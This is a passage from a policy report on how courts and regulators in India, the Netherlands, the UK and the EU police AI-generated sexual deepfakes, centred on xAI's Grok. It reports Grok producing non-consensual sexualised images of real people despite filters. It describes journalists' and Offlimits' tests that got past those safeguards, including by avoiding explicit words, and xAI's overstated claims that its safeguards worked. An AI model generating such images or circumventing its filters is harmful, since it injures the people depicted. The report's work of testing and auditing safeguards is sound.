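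Four months later the committee had met twice, and the ministry asked for three more months. Its new status report acknowledged that deepfakes had "no fixed definition" and that fake audio was hard to detect, according to ThePrint. The audio problem mattered because the Sadhguru and Warikoo videos both used imitation voices. The ministry could therefore hardly have told a judge how many deepfakes a platform had missed.

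The judges expected the committee's report by 21 July 2025, according to Storyboard18. Meanwhile, the Supreme Court of India (2025) declined to hear a similar petition and directed the petitioner to join the Delhi case. In the personality-rights suits, each claimant continued to supply the links. In October 2025 the Delhi High Court (2025) added another list to its order when the television anchor Sudhir Chaudhary found more videos on channels he had already sued.

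### The Sahyog portal

Officials can also demand removal without going to a judge, by sending notices through the Sahyog website under Section 79(3)(b) of the IT Act. A platform can lose its safe harbour if it doesn't quickly remove unlawful material after the government notifies it.

X challenged the Sahyog portal in the Karnataka High Court. It argued that Section 79(3)(b) does not empower officials to order blocking and that they have to use Section 69A, which has procedural safeguards, according to Bar & Bench's *Supreme Court stays High Court cases involving challenge to Centre's Sahyog portal*. The government described Sahyog as a tool for coordinating action against unlawful content, according to SFLC.in's *Analysis of X Corp v Union of India Judgement*. Justice M. Nagaprasanna dismissed X's petition on 24 September 2025. South First reports that he held X could not claim a violation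 of free speech because the constitution grants that right only to Indian citizens.

X appealed to a larger bench of the same court and denied intending to defy Indian law. It said it had received 29,118 government removal requests between January and June 2025 and complied with 26,641 of them, or 91.49%, according to LexisNexis' *X Corp challenges legality of 'Sahyog' portal takedown process before Karnataka HC*.

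This percentage measures how often X obeyed a notice, by X's own count. It doesn't show how much of the content is gone, because it would be the same if X had hidden a post only in India or if someone else had reposted the video an hour later. To check that, somebody would have to search again after the takedown, including from outside India and for copies posted by other accounts.

A high compliance rate is not necessarily good, because some of the notices may have targeted lawful posts. Ashwine Kumar Singh's *'Bid to eliminate the messenger'* (2026) reports that platforms have increasingly restricted posts by journalists, activists and political parties after such notices, and that users get little explanation or legal recourse.

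On 22 July 2026 the Supreme Court halted X's appeal and three related cases while it considered whether to hear them itself, as the government had requested. The Bombay High Court then adjourned its two cases indefinitely on 11 September (Benwal, 2026, *Bombay High Court Adjourns Sine Die Petition Filed By Kunal Kamra*). In a public-interest case about deepfakes, the Gujarat High Court had directed X to join Sahyog. In August X asked the court to modify that direction (LiveLaw, 2026, *X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction*).

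### Speed, contempt and the tools

Injunctions work best for a victim who wants particular videos removed. Warikoo had complained for months to Meta, the cybercrime police and a government appeals committee before a judge gave Meta 36 hours to remove the videos. An injunction can also protect lawful speech better than an official's notice, because a judge looks at the material first. When the politician Raghav Chadha asked for a broad takedown in July 2026, the Delhi High Court ordered the removal of only a few items and found the rest not defamatory, according to Jha's *Raghav Chadha personality rights*. This protection is weaker for copies that claimants report directly to a platform, because a judge reviews those only if there is a dispute.

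Judges can also punish disobedience themselves, whereas the IT ministry would have needed a court to find that X had lost its safe harbour. Under the Contempt of Courts Act, 1971, someone who wilfully disobeys a court order or breaks an undertaking (a formal promise to the court) faces up to six months in prison, a fine of up to 2,000 rupees, or both. The fine is trivial for Google or Meta, but the risk of prison gives their managers a reason to take an order seriously.

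The threat of contempt is strongest when the order is specific. If a listed link still works after 36 hours, the claimant has simple evidence of a breach, but must still prove that it was wilful. A wilful breach is much harder to prove when the judge has told a company only to "endeavour" to find copies. The threat also does little to deter anonymous fraudsters abroad.

These removal orders don't change what an AI generator can produce. Sadhguru's lawyers sued Google as the host of the videos on YouTube, although Google also makes video generators. In describing the fakes, they referred only to "modern technology and AI tools". The defendants in *Abhishek Sharma vs Ashok Kumar & Ors*, a cricketer's suit in which the Delhi High Court issued a decision on 23 November 2026, also included social media accounts, merchandise sellers, Amazon, Flipkart, Meta and X, but no company whose main business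 is AI.

Suing the maker of an image generator would be difficult when nobody knows which tool a fraudster used. With Grok, the tool was obvious because users asked for the images in public posts. In such a case, a judge can order the company to stop the generator from making them, as an Amsterdam court did in 2026. Somebody then has to test the generator to check compliance, because a list of links is no longer enough.

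## The Amsterdam ruling on Grok and the outside tests behind it

On 26 March 2026 a judge in Amsterdam banned xAI from letting Grok digitally undress people who live in the Netherlands. The company had insisted that its filters already prevented this. The judge relied largely on a video that a Dutch foundation had made with Grok three days before the hearing, and did not examine the filters or appoint an expert. Journalists and researchers had been getting similar results from Grok since January, when X first announced a fix.

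### What X restricted in January

On 14 January, X's safety team announced "technological measures" to stop the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, according to TechSpot (2026). The measures were to cover all users, including paying ones. Days earlier, X had limited Grok's image generation on the network to paying users. PBS reported that X also said it would block such images in places where they are illegal.

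This promise was narrower than it sounded because "the Grok account" is only the one that users address in public posts on X. People could also reach Grok through a chat feature inside X, the website Grok.com and a standalone app, and could make pictures and videos with a tool called Grok Imagine. PBS reported the same week that the standalone app still produced explicit images. X did not list the countries where it considered the images illegal, so a tester who obtained such an image could not tell whether the location block had failed or did not apply in that country.

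The public account's output did change. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, sampled 20,000 images that the account made around the New Year and found that about half showed people in minimal attire. By 13–14 January the share was below 10%, according to its *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026). This second measurement ended on the day of X's announcement, so the limit to paying users or some unannounced change probably explains most of the fall.

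On the website and in the app, AI Forensics found far more explicit material, including full nudity and sexual acts. It also analysed 2,000 user conversations on 19 January, and an "overwhelming" majority depicted nudity or sexual activity (Desmarais, 2026, *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images*). That share leaves out the requests that Grok refused, so it is not a failure rate. Some of the images may also have been within xAI's rules, since Elon Musk has said that Grok should allow upper-body nudity of imaginary adults (IBTimes UK, *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*). But AI Forensics also found images of people it suspected were minors, and reported the images to French regulators.

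### Nine reporters and their own photographs

Reuters' *Exclusive-Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes a test in which nine journalists counted both how often Grok complied and how often it refused. The six men and three women, based in the United States and Britain, uploaded fully clothed photographs of themselves and each other, according to the longer version of the story in the Irish Examiner, *Grok still produces sexualized images*. They asked Grok to show the subjects in sexually provocative or humiliating poses, and told it that the subjects were friends, colleagues or strangers who had not consented.

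| | 14–16 January | 27–28 January |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 55 | 43 |
| Sexualised images | 45 (82%) | 29 (67%) |

In 31 of the 45 successful cases in the first batch, the reporters had warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable. In 17, they had said they would use the picture to degrade the person. They also sent identical or nearly identical prompts to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, which all declined every time. xAI therefore could not easily argue that existing safeguards were unable to block such requests.

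The fall from 82% to 67% could easily be chance, so it is not good evidence that xAI had improved Grok between the two batches. If Grok had been equally likely to do what the prompts asked both times, samples of this size would differ by at least this much about one time in ten (a two-sided *p* of about 0.10). Fisher's exact test, which is better suited to small samples, gives about one in seven. The figures are compatible with anything from a fall of 32 percentage points to a rise of 3. The reporters would have needed about 140 prompts in each batch to have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size.

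The prompts also differed between the batches, so even a larger gap might have come from the wording. The prompts were not independent of each other either, because reporters who got one image sometimes made a more extreme request in the same conversation. A better test of whether Grok had changed would use the same prompts, in fresh conversations, on the same product on both dates. X and xAI did not tell Reuters what, if anything, they had changed between the two dates.

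The second batch is a better measure of how Grok behaved in late January. xAI later said that by 20 January it had put "stringent technical safeguards" in place worldwide against images of real people in revealing clothing. A week after that date, two-thirds of the reporters' prompts still worked. The sample is small, but the 95% range runs from about 52% to 80%, well above zero. Reuters gave one total for the chatbot without separating the products, so some of these results may have come from the standalone app, which xAI's statement did not mention.

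The reporters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, and Grok did not produce any, so the test provides little evidence about images that American laws on intimate deepfakes might cover. The test also shows that refusals are hard to interpret from outside. Of the 24 prompts that failed, only seven led to a message that the request was inappropriate. In other cases Grok gave no answer, showed an error or drew a different person. An error may be a safeguard or a fault that disappears on the next try.

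Safeguards may also protect some people better than others. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* reports that a reporter for The Verge got Grok to undress him in photographs for free through the app, the website and the chat feature on X. If xAI had concentrated on protecting women, Reuters' test, which was run by six men and three women, could overstate how often Grok undressed women. Reuters did not publish separate figures for men and women.

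### What Offlimits and xAI told the judge

*Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that combats online sexual abuse, thought regulators were moving too slowly. On 4 February, Offlimits demanded that xAI and two X companies stop Grok from producing the images. When it got no answer, it started summary proceedings, a fast Dutch procedure in which a judge gives a provisional ruling based on what seems plausible.

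According to the Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026), Offlimits asked for a ban on sexual images that undress real people without their explicit consent, and another on child sexual abuse material. The first claim relied on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, because Grok processes a person's data when it alters a photograph of them. The second relied on general Dutch tort law, since the child in such an image may be fictional. Offlimits also asked that the companies confirm in writing that they had complied, and how.

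On 6 March the companies' lawyers replied that their clients "categorically reject any suggestion" that Grok permitted either kind of image. They said that since about 4 January, filters had rejected certain classes of request, including those for child abuse material, before Grok could act on them. They added that by 20 January, xAI had restricted images of real people in revealing clothing on Grok.com, in the chat feature inside X and through the public Grok account.

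The two sides met on 9 March, and Offlimits said that its own tests still produced such images. The lawyers asked for the account, the tool, the exact prompts, the dates and the results. The request was reasonable, because engineers need to reproduce a failure to fix it. But it also carried a risk that Casper and colleagues describe, that a company will block only the prompts it has seen. Offlimits made new examples after the meeting and sent them on 11 March, a day before the hearing.

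Judge E.A. Messer compared the companies' statements with each other and with this evidence.

| What the companies told the court | What weakened it |
|---|---|
| Grok could not respond to requests for child abuse material | They also argued that a 100% guarantee was technically impossible |
| The January safeguards covered Grok.com and Grok inside X | They did not explain why the standalone app was missing from the list |
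| Grok did not permit intimate images of real people without consent | On 9 March Offlimits made a sexualised video from a photograph of a real man |
| Grok inside X refused when they repeated Offlimits' prompts | They had not tested prompts that gave an underage age, because the law forbids it |

Offlimits stated that Grok had never checked whether the man in the video had consented, and the companies did not dispute this, so the judge did not have to find out whether he had. The judge also remarked that Offlimits had made the video on the same day that the companies denied it was possible. According to the judgment's chronology, the denial came three days before the video was made, but the companies maintained it in court, so the error makes little difference.

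### Why the judge needed no engineers

The judge asked whether the companies had shown that their filters worked, and whether Offlimits had given good reason to doubt it. This put the burden of proof on the companies and avoided a technical inquiry into how well the filters worked. The judge could see from the companies' letters that they had described their safeguards without proving them effective.

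The companies made the judge's task easier by claiming too much. They were right that nobody can guarantee a failure rate of zero, but they had also claimed that Grok could not generate the images, and one video was enough to refute that. If they had instead claimed that Grok failed on fewer than one in 10,000 requests for such images, and had supplied the test results, the judge would have had to ask how they chose the prompts and whether that rate was acceptable, and would probably have needed an expert.

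The companies' own rerun of Offlimits' prompts was weak evidence, because it covered the chat feature inside X and a few refusals there are consistent with a high failure rate. Offlimits' video doesn't show whether such failures were common, because the judgment does not record how many attempts Offlimits made before Grok produced it. That would matter if a court had to estimate the harm, but it mattered much less when the question was whether to order a company to do what it said it was already doing.

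The evidence on child abuse material was thinner. Offlimits submitted images of a fictional girl who it said was about 14, one of them sexualised but without explicit nudity. The judge left open whether that image was illegal, and found that doubt remained about the safeguards. A company that is legally barred from trying prohibited requests cannot know how its system would answer them. Instead of admitting this, the companies told the court that such images were impossible.

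The companies also argued that users make the images and Grok is only a tool. The judge replied that this did not rule out a ban, because xAI controls what Grok can do and is therefore the right party to prevent unlawful images. The judge did not decide whether xAI is also liable for the images. Golunova (2026), in *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*, likewise reads the ruling as requiring the companies to prevent unlawful output even though other people write the prompts.

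### The order and the daily penalty

The judge granted almost everything Offlimits asked for. xAI may not generate or distribute sexual images that partly or wholly undress people living in the Netherlands without their explicit consent, and may not produce or distribute child sexual abuse material there. X's Irish company, which runs the network in Europe, may not offer Grok on X while Grok breaches either ban. For X Corp., the American company, the same condition applies only to the first ban, because the judge had no jurisdiction over images of fictional people distributed outside the Netherlands.

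Each of the three companies must pay Offlimits €100,000 for every day or part of a day it fails to comply, up to €10 million. The caps total €30 million. A company that breached the order every day would reach its cap after 100 days and would owe nothing more under this judgment for further breaches.

The order has no permitted failure rate. The judge reasoned that if the companies had made the images impossible to generate, as they claimed, they would never have to pay. The companies could object that no image generator can meet this standard with certainty. However, xAI can avoid most of the risk by removing the feature that edits photographs of people.

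Each company must also confirm to Offlimits in writing that it has complied, and explain how. Jahangir reported a deadline of ten working days after service of the judgment, but the published text doesn't contain one. In the Dutch original, Rechtbank Amsterdam's *Vonnis in kort geding* (2026), the paragraphs that require confirmation from the two X companies cite the wrong numbered parts of the order, although Offlimits' claim makes the intention clear.

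The confirmation is another compliance promise, and the judge did not say how many tests it must report or which products they must cover. But it goes to Offlimits, which has already caught Grok failing and would receive the penalty if Grok failed again. India's IT ministry had neither reason to keep testing. Offlimits would presumably need evidence for each day it claims a penalty for, so one successful prompt in April would not prove a breach in May. It could simply run a few tests every day and keep dated recordings.

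Those tests would need photographs of people who live in the Netherlands, since the first ban protects only them. Grok can't determine from a photograph where someone lives, so Offlimits (2026) argues that xAI has to withdraw the undressing function worldwide. The judge did not explicitly order this, but it is hard to see how else xAI could comply. If it blocked the function only for users in the Netherlands, someone in another country could still upload a picture of a Dutch resident.

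### After the judgment

By early December 2026 there was no public report of an appeal or of Offlimits claiming a penalty. The companies' written confirmation does not appear to be public either. The companies may have complied, Offlimits may have stopped testing, or the two sides may be dealing with the matter privately.

In June the magazine WIRED reviewed hundreds of public Grok Imagine links on Grok.com. Dozens led to sexualised images and videos, some made without the subject's consent, according to Social Media Today. IBTimes UK reported that famous women were among the subjects, and that users often got past the filters by avoiding explicit words.

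Social Media Today concluded that Grok was still generating such images. The links are evidence that xAI was still hosting them, but an image online in June could have been made before the judgment, so a tester would need to know its creation date. The date may not matter under the Dutch order, because it also bans distribution. If one of the women lived in the Netherlands and had not consented, the working link could itself be evidence of a breach. The reports don't say whether this was true of any of them.

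An EU-wide ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in the first week of December. Vergnolle (2026) asks in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* whether Europe needed more rules or only had to enforce its existing ones. The Amsterdam case supports the second view to some extent, since the judge relied on existing data protection and tort law. But enforcement depended on a foundation that was willing to test Grok and go to court.

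### Jess Asato's claim in London

Jess Asato, a Labour member of the British Parliament, sued xAI in June for misuse of private information and breaches of data protection law. She wants permanent protection from an English court, for herself alone. Users began asking Grok for sexualised images of her around 11 January, after she had criticised its misuse. They also made a video in which she appears to be drugged with chloroform and prepared for a sexual assault. *A UK MP’s lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers* (Stanciuc, 2026) calls the case the first high-profile British test of whether a developer is directly liable for what its AI generates.

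In July Asato asked for a compliance order under section 167 of the Data Protection Act 2018. According to JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk’s xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026), the order would require xAI to erase all copies of the images and take "effective and permanent technical measures" to stop Grok from making pictures of her or learning from her data. Her lawyers allege that Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each conversation, stated that there were no restrictions on adult sexual content and that Grok should assume good intent. If they are right, part of the cause is a text that a judge can read without technical help.

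xAI, which now calls itself SpaceXSI, filed its defence on 29 October. It says that it has removed the images that broke its terms, including the chloroform video, according to Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026). It left others online, arguing that sensible viewers would recognise them as fictitious and that they therefore do not breach her privacy. It also says that it did not determine what users wrote in their prompts, and that Asato is not entitled to the order. She replies that the company rewrote users' requests to add graphic details of its own and published the results from an account it controls.

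If Asato wins, the judge will have to define "effective and permanent" in terms that someone can check. Section 167 lets a court order a company to take specified steps, but English judges have long been wary of orders that need continuing supervision. In 1997, in Co-operative Insurance v Argyll Stores, the House of Lords refused to make a supermarket stay open, partly because the parties might keep returning to court over whether it was complying. Lord Hoffmann contrasted such an order with one to achieve a result, where a judge can inspect the finished work. Asato is asking for a result, but a single inspection would not be enough, because each new version of Grok could undo it.

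A judge could deal with this by naming the products the order covers, setting a maximum failure rate and requiring new tests whenever the company changes the model. An independent expert could run the tests with prompts the company has not seen. If Grok failed more often than the order allowed, Asato could go back to court and, if necessary, ask the judge to punish the company for contempt.

Such tests can harm Asato, because each failure creates another abusive image of her. The expert could use photographs of consenting volunteers for most of them, but this would not work if the company complied with the order by training its filters to recognise her face. Somebody would then have to test with pictures of Asato, with her permission, and keep the results sealed. Such a filter would also require the company to store data about her face, and it would not protect other women whose photographs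 users upload.

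## Ofcom, the European Commission and the reports X must file

Jess Asato sued xAI on her own behalf, but Britain also has a regulator, Ofcom, which enforces the Online Safety Act 2023 on social networks such as X. Its chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, told MPs in October 2026 that Ofcom had 450 more people than before it took on online safety, according to the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *The work of Ofcom* (2026). The European Commission supervises X under the Digital Services Act (DSA). Both regulators can demand a company's internal data and fine it without first going to court, but they still depend heavily on what X reports about itself. X met its speed targets in Britain, but Ofcom still doubted the results. In the EU, X left Grok out of its risk reports.

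### X's targets for hate and terror reports

On 15 May 2026 Ofcom accepted a set of public commitments from X on illegal hate and terrorist content. This content need not involve AI at all. But the commitments include two things that X's assurances to India about Grok lacked, which are numerical targets and a schedule of reports. In the version published by Ofcom (2026), X agreed to:

- review suspected illegal hate and terrorist content within 24 hours of a report on average, calculated as a mean over three months
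- review at least 85% of it within 48 hours over the same period
- block UK access to accounts reported for illegal terrorist content, if X determines that a terrorist organisation banned in the UK runs them or has someone run them on its behalf
- consult experts about its reporting system, because some organisations could not tell whether X had received or acted on their reports

X also agreed to send Ofcom performance data every quarter for a year. The two time targets cover only reports made through X's dedicated UK tool for illegal content. Posts that nobody reports, or that people report another way, don't affect the figures.

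The targets also allow long delays. Suppose X receives 1,000 reports and reviews 850 after one hour and 150 after six days. The mean is about 22.5 hours and 85% of the reviews are on time, so X meets both targets. If the 150 are the difficult cases, some of the most dangerous posts could stay up for almost a week. Ofcom could spot this by asking for the longest waiting times as well as the average.

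Ofcom's *Monitoring X’s response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest* (2026) announced X's first quarterly report on 14 October. X had met the agreed speed targets, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). But Ofcom was still concerned about how effectively X took down illegal content and planned to keep discussing the results with the company, according to Telecompaper's *Ofcom updates on X content monitoring and Grok investigation*.

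### Fast reviews and correct decisions

X promised to "review and assess" reported posts within a certain time, so it can meet its targets and still make the wrong decisions. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 reports concern illegal posts, and X rejects all 1,000 within an hour. It would beat both targets, and all 400 illegal posts would stay online. There is no evidence that X did this, but its speed figures would not reveal it.

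The share of reported posts that X removes would not settle the question either, because users also report lawful posts that they dislike.

To measure accuracy, someone has to re-review a sample of the posts. With 385 randomly chosen decisions, Ofcom could estimate X's error rate to within about five percentage points, with 95% confidence. The reviewers would need to know British law on hate speech and terrorism, but they wouldn't need to be engineers. Ofcom should draw the sample itself from a full list that includes the rejected reports. It should also have two people judge each post separately, because whether a post is hate speech often depends on context and reviewers will sometimes disagree.

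Ofcom has already independently reviewed examples of suspected illegal posts sent by groups such as the Community Security Trust and Tech Against Terrorism. These examples show that illegal posts remain on some of the largest social networks, but not how often X decides wrongly, because the groups were looking for bad posts. In May, Ofcom also planned a large-scale analysis of how quickly and effectively X and other platforms deal with such content once they know about it. If the analysis uses random samples, it could provide X's error rate.

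Speed targets are still useful because they give X a reason to employ enough moderators and let Ofcom compare one quarter with the next. But Ofcom's statement includes no penalty for missing them.

### Ofcom's investigation of Grok

Ofcom opened its Grok investigation on 12 January 2026. It is examining whether X's Irish company has met its duties to assess risks, protect users from illegal content such as intimate image abuse, and keep children away from pornography.

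The Act requires "proportionate" measures, so one unlawful image does not prove a breach. When it opened the case, Ofcom explained that its codes of practice describe measures a company can take, such as an accessible complaints process, enough trained moderators and a system for removing illegal content quickly. A company that follows the codes counts as complying with the duties they cover. Ofcom may therefore spend much of its time checking whether a process exists, which is easier than checking whether it works.

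Ofcom confirmed that X had taken measures to stop people from using the Grok account to create intimate images, according to the law firm Katten's *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms*. But Reuters reporters were still getting sexualised images from Grok in late January. Cheshire told MPs that Ofcom had not known what Grok did with "nudification" until it investigated.

By mid-October Ofcom had not decided whether X had broken the law over Grok. But the evidence it had gathered showed that, under specific conditions, accounts X had not verified as belonging to adults could still open pornography meant to be behind an age check, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). This fault had no direct connection with the reports about Grok that led to the investigation. When Ofcom raised it, X immediately changed its system to block unverified accounts consistently.

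This shows what a regulator can achieve with access to data and people who can analyse it. The fix is also easy to check, because Ofcom knows the conditions under which the age check failed and can recreate them with an unverified account, which the system should now block every time. Ofcom has not said on its case page whether it repeated the test after the fix, but The News International reports that it will continue to monitor X's age checks.

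After X made the change, Ofcom stopped pursuing the part of the case about protecting children from harmful content. It made no findings and said it might return to this part if new information emerged. Ofcom wants to move faster on illegal content, which is reasonable after nine months of investigation. But X faces no penalty for the period when its age check was faulty, and the public does not learn how long that was.

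If Ofcom finds reasonable grounds to believe that X broke its remaining duties, it will issue a provisional notice and let X respond before making a final decision. It can then fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases it can ask a court to make payment services and advertisers withdraw from X, or make internet providers block it. Ofcom expected to publish another update before the end of 2026.

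The investigation does not cover the standalone Grok app. Ofcom said in an earlier update that the Act generally does not apply to images a chatbot makes without searching the internet, unless they are pornographic or can be shared with the chatbot's other users. For pornographic images, the service must check users' ages, but this does not protect the person pictured. Ofcom's powers were therefore weakest over the Grok website and app, where AI Forensics had found the most explicit images. At the time of the update, Ofcom was not investigating xAI, but it continued to demand answers about Grok's risks.

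### What Ofcom can demand

Section 100 of the Act lets Ofcom demand any information it needs for its online safety work. Ofcom can also order a company to carry out a test or demonstration and let Ofcom's staff watch remotely. In principle, Ofcom could choose a set of prompts and watch X run them on Grok. X would know that Ofcom was watching, so Ofcom would also need to test Grok from ordinary accounts.

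Under section 104, Ofcom can require a report from a "skilled person", an outside expert whom it appoints or approves. The company must cooperate and pay for the work. Ofcom controls who carries out this third-party audit and what they examine, so it could use one to make up for a shortage of its own engineers. Ofcom's case page on X mentions neither a skilled person's report nor a live demonstration.

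A company must give accurate answers to a formal demand, and Ofcom can fine it if it doesn't. Knowingly or recklessly giving a materially false answer is also a crime. However, someone has to discover the falsehood first. In 2024 Ofcom fined TikTok £1.875 million, under an earlier law, for inaccurate data about its parental controls, but Ofcom learned of the error from TikTok itself.

The criminal offence applies to answers to a formal notice. Ofcom could therefore demand the figures in X's quarterly reports under section 100, which would remove any doubt about whether the offence covers them.

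A company can also ignore a regulator's request for information. In September, Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and another £30,000 for not responding to an information request. The provider could not hide the breach by staying silent, because any visitor can see whether a website checks ages. But if only a company's internal records show a breach, it may lose less money by paying a small fine for not responding than by handing them over.

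### The court ruling on data demands

In February 2026 Ofcom sent Meta, TikTok and X formal demands for six kinds of information, including user numbers, details of content moderation, and how many UK users had appealed internally against moderation decisions. It also asked how many people had seen harmful content, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog* (2026).

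The companies challenged the information requests in the High Court. X said its request was the most burdensome it had received from any regulator and that complying would cost millions of pounds. On 30 October the court dismissed the case and rejected the argument that the requests were disproportionate.

The companies also argued that Ofcom was avoiding the limits of a separate part of the Act, under which platforms publish transparency reports. Those reports cover less information, and Ofcom could not have required them before June 2026. According to Administrative Court Blog's *Information notices under the Online Safety Act* (2026), the judges agreed that a public body cannot use a general power to avoid the safeguards attached to a more specific one. But they found the companies' argument not reasonably arguable, because the two powers have different purposes. Transparency reports inform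 the public, while section 100 gives Ofcom information for its own work.

Another argument was that Ofcom had decided to collect the data before it had the power to do so, and then looked for a justification. The judges accepted that Ofcom may have wanted the data for some time, but it had consulted before issuing the notices and had not closed its mind.

The ruling makes it harder for a company to refuse a broad request. It also lets Ofcom see data that the public cannot, and the judges noted that Ofcom might not be able to publish what it receives lawfully. Researchers and victims may therefore have to trust Ofcom's reading of the figures. The dispute took about eight months to resolve, which is a long time when a company can change its chatbot in a day.

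### The EU's yearly risk reports

Under the DSA, a very large platform must assess each year how its service could spread illegal content or harm people's rights, and then reduce those risks. It must also assess any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks before launching it. An independent auditor checks the platform's compliance once a year.

| Stage | Who does the work | How a problem can slip through |
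|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | The platform | It omits a product or rates a risk too low |
| Yearly audit | A firm that the platform chooses and pays | The auditor accepts the platform's description of its service |
| Publication | The platform | The reports come out months later, without the parts it considers confidential |
| Investigation | The Commission | It starts after the harm has happened |

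The auditor gets much better access than an outside tester. The platform must provide the relevant data, let the auditor into its premises and answer questions. The auditor then gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative, and recommends changes unless it is fully positive. The platform has a month to adopt the recommendations or explain why it won't.

The Commission can also demand documents, inspect offices, order access to algorithms and appoint outside experts. It can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the DSA, and up to 1% for giving incorrect or misleading information.

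### The missing assessment of Grok

X has produced three annual reports under this system, and Vergnolle found that none of them mentioned or assessed Grok as a potential risk. X had time to include it, since Grok had been available on X since 2023 and had been able to generate images there since August 2024. If X expected the photo-editing button launched in December 2025 to have a critical effect on its risks, it should have assessed the button before the launch.

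X might argue that Grok is a separate service belonging to xAI. Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between the two and concluded that Grok is either part of X's service or a "related system", which the DSA also covers. The Commission or a court could reject this legal interpretation, but it is plausible because users could call on Grok in public posts and X published the results.

X did assess the risk of child sexual abuse material on its network. Vergnolle reports that X described the subject as "highly adversarial" but considered its controls adequate and rated the risk as low. She contrasts this rating with an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok generated at least 23,000 such images. X's reports discussed protecting minors mostly in terms of checking ages and limiting children's access to the platform, although an image generator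 can harm a child who has never used X.

Vergnolle's article doesn't report what X's auditors said about the omission. An auditor who approved X's risk assessment without asking about Grok would have accepted the company's own choice of what to examine. If an auditor objected, the Commission had a warning before the scandal. X must publish its audit reports, so anyone can check whether they mention Grok, although X may remove confidential passages.

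A thorough auditor could also have found things that a tester cannot see. For instance, Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, which an auditor could check against staff records in a day.

On 26 January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of Grok. The investigation was still open in early December. The Commission can show that X failed to assess Grok by pointing out that X's reports omit it and establishing that they should have included it. This requires no testing. But to find out whether X has since reduced the risk, the Commission would have to test Grok or examine someone else's tests.

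### The action plan of July 2026

The Commission has already fined X €120 million, but for other breaches. In December 2025 it found that X had misled users with its blue checkmarks, had not met its transparency obligations, and had failed to give researchers access to public data. X appealed in February 2026.

On 15 July, the Commission accepted X's plan to correct these problems, according to BSS's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026). X promised researchers better access, including to information about advertisements, and timely responses. It had already changed the description of accounts with blue checkmarks from "verified" to "premium". X has six months to carry out the plan, so the deadline falls in mid-January 2027.

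An external auditor will then check the work. The DSA requires an action plan of this kind to name the auditor and give the audit's method and timing, so the Commission can object to a weak check before it starts. Researchers can also check part of the plan by applying for data and recording how long X takes to respond.

The plan does not require X to change Grok, but better access to public data could help researchers count the sexualised images Grok posts on X, as AI Forensics did in January. That access would not cover images that users make privately in the app.

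The Commission obtained a stronger kind of promise from Meta. On 30 November 2026, it announced in *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA* that Meta would make it easier to report illegal content on Facebook and Instagram and to challenge moderation decisions. The Commission made these commitments legally binding and gave Meta four months to implement them. If Meta breaks them, the Commission can fine it without having to prove the original breach.

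### Checking the ban on "nudification" tools

The EU's December 2026 ban on AI tools that undress people is part of the AI Act. The Act calls a company that puts an AI system on the market a "provider", so xAI is the provider of Grok. A "deployer" under the Act is a person or organisation that uses such a system in its work, which is a narrower meaning than the usual one in this report.

National market surveillance authorities, which also check the safety of ordinary products, enforce most of the AI Act's bans. The Commission's AI Office can supervise a system if the same company developed the system and its underlying general-purpose model, as xAI did with Grok. The AI Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for prohibited practices.

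EU product safety law lets national authorities obtain samples under a cover identity. An official could use this power to open an ordinary account and send requests without telling the company, so the company couldn't prepare special answers for the regulator. The test also wouldn't rely on the company to decide which products are covered, as the DSA's yearly audits do.

The check is simple for an app that exists only to undress people in photos, because its advertising and a few trials with a consenting adult's photo should reveal what it does. It is much harder for a general image generator such as Grok, which has many lawful uses and may refuse most prohibited requests. The AI Act's enforcement rules do not set a number of tests or an acceptable failure rate. Unless the authorities agree on both, one country's regulator could clear Grok after it refuses 20 requests, while another country's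 regulator finds a failure on the 50th attempt.

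## Data protection authorities and AI companies' assurances

Anyone who trains an AI system on Europeans' personal data has to comply with the GDPR, the data protection law on which the Amsterdam judge relied. The national authorities that enforce it can demand documents, audit companies, enter their premises and examine their data and equipment, so the law lets them check far more than someone with a user account can. They can also fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But many lack the staff to use these powers on an AI company. When OpenAI and X promised to change how they used personal data, the authorities relied heavily on what the companies told them.

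### A shortage of technical staff

Between June 2022 and June 2023 the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) held 70 interviews with officials from the data protection authorities of all 27 member states. In FRA's *GDPR in practice* (2024), several of these officials describe the authorities as mostly unprepared to understand and supervise new technologies such as AI. They found it hard to hire IT experts because they competed with private companies for them. Some authorities recruit through general civil service competitions, which tend to attract generalists who have to learn on the job.

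The authorities must also deal with every complaint they receive, and some had no time left to open investigations of their own. This makes compliance promises especially hard to police. People complain when a company ignores their request, but hardly anyone can tell whether an AI company has left their posts out of its training data, so a broken promise to exclude them may never lead to a complaint.

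Officials who want a larger budget have a reason to stress how little they can do. However, FRA found similar shortages in 2010 and 2014, and the authorities have taken on more tasks since then.

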